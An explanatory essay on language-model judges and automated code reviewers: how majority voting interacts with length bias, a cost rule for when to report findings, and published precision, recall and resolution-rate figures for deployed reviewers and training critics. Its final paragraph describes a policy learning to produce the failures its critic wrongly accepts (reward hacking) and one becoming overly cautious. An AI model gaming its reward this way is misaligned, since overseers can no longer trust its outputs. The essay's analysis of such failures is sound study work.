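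Averaging scores over several runs brings the result closer to the judge's mean score, which may not be close to the true quality. Suppose a judge gives a long, wrong answer a mean of 7.2 and a short, correct one a mean of 6.8. In a single run, the judge will sometimes score the correct answer higher by chance, but with enough runs, the wrong answer will almost always have the higher average.

Most judges will be reliable on some pairs and biased on others. Take a judge that picks the better answer in 70% of runs on three fifths of the pairs. On the rest, it does so in only 30% of runs because it is drawn to the longer answer. If the runs are otherwise independent, majority voting gives these results:

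| Runs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on pairs with the length bias | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 21 | 97% | 3% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The overall figure improves slowly and then levels off, which hides how much worse the judge has become on two fifths of the pairs. Scores in a real test could level off for the same reason, or because the remaining labels are noisy. To tell the difference, a developer can check how often the runs agree on the pairs that the vote gets wrong. If nearly all of them choose the wrong answer, more runs won't help.

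Some biases are easier to remove because the developer can vary what causes them. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, the developer can show it each pair in both orders, so that the preference helps each answer equally often. Swapping the order doesn't affect a preference for length, since the longer answer is longer in either position. Removing that preference requires changing the judge, its instructions or the answers it compares. One way to test for it is to pad a correct answer with harmless repetition and see whether its average score rises.

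## Choosing between missed errors and false alarms

Search and pooling can make a critic report more errors, but they usually add false alarms too. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A programmer has to read and check a code reviewer's comments, while a critic that supplies rewards during training takes up nobody's time.

### When a finding is worth reporting

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT. They want it to report the findings with the highest value of

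p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the cost that catching the error saves, V is the cost of checking the finding, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Reporting is worthwhile when this value is positive, which means

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a real bug would cost 30 minutes later, checking a finding takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The threshold is then 15/40, or 0.375. A finding with a 50% chance of being right saves 5 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 7. Other invented costs give very different thresholds:

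| Finding | S (minutes) | V | F | Report if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 30 | 5 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Bug that could take a service offline | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| The same, but hard to check | 600 | 60 | 10 | 11.5% |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to check | 30 | 60 | 10 | Never |
| Spelling mistake in a code comment | 2 | 5 | 10 | Never |

Trębacz and colleagues likewise point out that a correct comment about a typo in someone's private notebook may do more harm than good. Checking a comment can also take an hour. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls dismissing some of the reviewer's comments and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right.

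Unlike the length modifier in Force Sampling Beam Search, the cost rule accounts for how serious each bug is, so it can justify a comment that is probably wrong if the bug would be serious.

The rule can also set how many runs must agree. Suppose a critic makes eight passes over a batch of code changes and produces these findings:

| Passes that report the finding | Findings | Share that are real | Average value of reporting one |
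|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15% | −9 minutes |
| 2 or 3 | 40 | 45% | +3 minutes |
| 4 or more | 30 | 80% | +17 minutes |

For ordinary bugs, the critic should report only findings that appear in at least two passes, which saves programmers 630 minutes in total. Under the "any run" rule, they would lose 270 minutes, because the single-pass findings waste more time than the others save. But if each real bug would take up 600 minutes of their time, even the findings in the first row are worth reporting.

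The rule needs good estimates of p and treats F as fixed. In practice, a programmer who has seen many false alarms may stop reading the comments, including the correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues favour precision over recall because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole repository and run programs. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

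Developers control the balance with written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. A project can also keep its own instructions in an AGENTS.md file.

Instructions can supply knowledge as well as shift the threshold. Daniel Vaughan's *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) summarises a newer OpenAI test that used requirements specific to one codebase, of the kind its experienced reviewers would know. The model reviewer caught 58% of the violations without special rules and 98% with them. A rule can only help with mistakes that someone has thought to describe, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar bugs.

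OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the changed lines, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for code review, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. However, Trębacz says even these engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain, so their ratings must contain some errors.

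Another experiment varied how much computation the reviewer could use. The reviewer was tested on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Even with little computation, it found a large share of the serious problems. Trębacz and colleagues say that more computation mainly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. That claim is harder to assess than the one about recall, because the published curves show only recall, and a list of known problems can't be used to check whether a new finding is correct. The list may also leave out the hardest problems, since it includes only those an earlier model found.

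At low budgets, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human code. In actual use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. These are OpenAI's own figures from late 2025. The lower rate could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms on Codex's code, or that the problems it found there were less important.

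Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code, though they acknowledge the two sets of changes may differ. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The share of comments that lead to a change wouldn't reveal this, because an overlooked mistake produces no comment.

### Reviewers that make several passes

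Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a reviewer called Bugbot in July 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes how the launch version worked:

1. It made eight passes over the changed code, with the changes in a different order each time.
2. It grouped reports of the same bug.
3. It discarded any bug that only one pass had reported.
4. It merged each group into one description and removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings.
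5. A validator model looked for remaining false alarms, and Bugbot then removed bugs it had posted before.

Shuffling the changes was meant to vary the reasoning, so that the passes would be less likely to make the same mistakes. Kaplan calls the third step majority voting, but a bug needed reports from only two of the eight passes. If the passes are independent, a bug that each pass has a 40% chance of finding is kept 89% of the time. A bug that each pass has a 10% chance of finding is kept only 19% of the time, compared with 57% under the "any run" rule.

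Cursor later replaced the fixed passes with an agent that calls tools and decides where to look more closely. The earlier prompts had to restrain the model, but the agent was too cautious, so the developers told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and report problems even when it was unsure. By January 2026, the share of reported bugs that authors fixed had risen from 52% to over 70%, and the average number of reports per review from 0.4 to 0.7. Kaplan credits the agent with the largest gains, but both increases reflect 40 major experiments, so they don't isolate the effect of dropping the fixed passes.

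*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated review more directly, on 1,000 pull requests from popular Python projects. The same model reviewed each pull request up to ten times, and one more call merged the reviews and dropped points that seemed wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small 2025 model, ten reviews raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. These numbers imply that the merging step removed enough false reports to keep precision at about 17% despite the extra reviews.

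Most of the gain came from the first five reviews. Five reviews with Flash had a slightly higher F1 than one review with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (20.5% versus 19.4%) and cost about a third less. But precision of 17% would still be too low in the ordinary example, where a finding needs a 37.5% chance of being right.

Better merging may not fix this. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms from single reviews with Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed 48 to a failure to understand the surrounding code. In one case, the review flagged a line that might fail if a variable had the wrong type, although the same code change had given the variable the right type. If every pass misses the same context, they can all raise the same false alarm, and their agreement can make it look like a real error.

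Anthropic's code reviewer, described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, also separates finding bugs from checking them. Several agents search in parallel, verify the bugs to remove false alarms, and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, which the cost rule leaves out. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but precision could still be below 99% because an engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

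Deployed reviewers differ greatly in how much they report. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several on a benchmark called AACR-Bench:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 28% | 5% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus | 16% | 13% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |

The paper introduces the tool in the last row, so the comparison isn't independent. Still, Codex's results fit OpenAI's stated preference for precision, and its recall suggests how many errors it might miss as a result.

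### What resolution rates leave out

Companies often judge their reviewers by resolution rate, the share of findings that the author acts on. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports these rates for public repositories, with a language model deciding whether the final code addressed each comment:

| Reviewer | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78% |
| Greptile | 63% |
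| CodeRabbit | 49% |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% |
| Codex | 45% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 31% |

This is Cursor's own comparison with its competitors, and the products may have reviewed different kinds of code. Zhao also treats every unresolved finding as a false alarm, which is too strict because a code author may agree with a comment but decide that the problem isn't worth fixing.

The share of comments rated useful depends heavily on the definition of "useful". *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex on open-source Python projects. It counted a comment as useful if a person had marked its discussion as resolved or said that the problem was fixed. By this measure, 71% of the comments were useful, even though most of the resolved comments came from Copilot, which scored 47% in Zhao's comparison. Developers can mark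 a discussion as resolved without changing the code, so this measure probably overcounts useful comments.

Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the study, only 1,056 received a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are mostly unknown. In a sample of those with replies, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the author had chosen the design on purpose.

Even if the resolution rate measures precision perfectly, reporting findings that lower it can save more time. Suppose a reviewer has ten findings with a 90% chance of being right and ten with a 50% chance. At the ordinary costs, reporting only the first ten saves 210 minutes on average and gives a rate of 90%. Reporting all 20 saves 260 minutes but lowers the rate to 70%. The cost rule applies to each additional finding, so it favors reporting the second ten because each saves time on average, even though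 they lower the rate across all findings.

Resolution rates also leave out missed errors. OpenAI describes how Datadog, a software monitoring company, tried to measure these by reconstructing pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and running Codex on each one. This test covers only errors that contributed to known incidents, but those errors have a high S.

### Critics that supply rewards

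Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic used in training, unlike a deployed reviewer, should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The cost rule supports this, because nobody has to read the findings during training and V is close to zero. A critic in training can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

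Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) seem to say the reverse in *OS-Themis*, that rewards need high precision more than high recall. Their critic judges agents that operate phones and computers, giving a reward of 1 if an attempt completed the task and 0 if it failed. It picks out the key steps, checks each one, and looks for overlooked flaws before giving a verdict.

The disagreement mostly disappears once one asks what the critic is detecting. Li and colleagues measure precision and recall for successes, while Trębacz and colleagues talk about detecting errors. Take 60 sound answers and 40 flawed ones, and two invented critics:

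| Critic | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Precision on errors | Recall on errors | Precision on success | Recall on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 | 12 | 75% | 90% | 92% | 80% |
| Sparing | 24 | 3 | 89% | 60% | 78% | 95% |

The strict critic has high recall on errors, so the answers it accepts are mostly sound. The reasoning in both papers would favor it for training. A pooling rule's name also depends on whether it describes accepting or rejecting answers. Li and colleagues found that requiring every vote to be "success" raised precision and lowered recall. For rejecting answers, this is the "any run" rule, because one vote against an answer is enough to reject it.

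#### How strict a reward should be

Li and colleagues support their view with a simple model of training. Let a be the share of successful attempts that the critic accepts, b the share of failed attempts it accepts, and q the share of the policy's attempts that succeed. The average reward is

b + (a − b) × q

Training raises this average by raising q, and the update is proportional to a − b. If the critic accepts failures as often as successes, the policy gets no signal to favor successes.

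This model supports a balanced critic more than a strict one, because lowering b by one point helps exactly as much as raising a by one point. Precision can improve while the training signal gets weaker. For example, when one attempt in five succeeds, lowering a from 90% to 70% and b from 10% to 5% raises precision from 69% to 78% but reduces a − b from 80 points to 65.

Li and colleagues tested versions of their critic on 700 successful and 709 failed attempts. The last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

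| Version | Precision on success | Recall on success (a) | Failures accepted (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search for overlooked flaws | 85.7% | 88.4% | 14.6% | 73.8 |
| Full version | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 76.0 |
| Success only if every key step passes | 89.7% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 4.4 |

Searching for overlooked flaws raised precision by 7 points but a − b by only about 2. In the last row, an over-sensitive critic rejected an attempt for any failed step, which removed nearly all the rewards because agents often make a wrong click and recover.

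The training experiments don't settle how much precision matters by itself. Li and colleagues trained two small agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using different critics, and tested them on a set of Android tasks:

| Critic | Precision on success | Recall on success | 4B agent's score | 8B agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 89.7% | 26.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
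| ZeroGUI | 85.5% | 70.9% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis | 92.8% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis had the highest precision and the highest recall, so either could explain its lead. SEAgent had higher precision than ZeroGUI but much lower recall, and each produced the better agent once.

There is still a reason to worry more about accepted failures. A real policy can find the particular failures that its critic accepts and produce more of them, as in overoptimisation. The simple model leaves this out because it has only one kind of failure. Randomly rejecting good answers mostly slows training. But if the critic consistently rejects one kind of good answer, the policy learns to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a policy trained too hard against such checks may become overly cautious or write in a stilted style.
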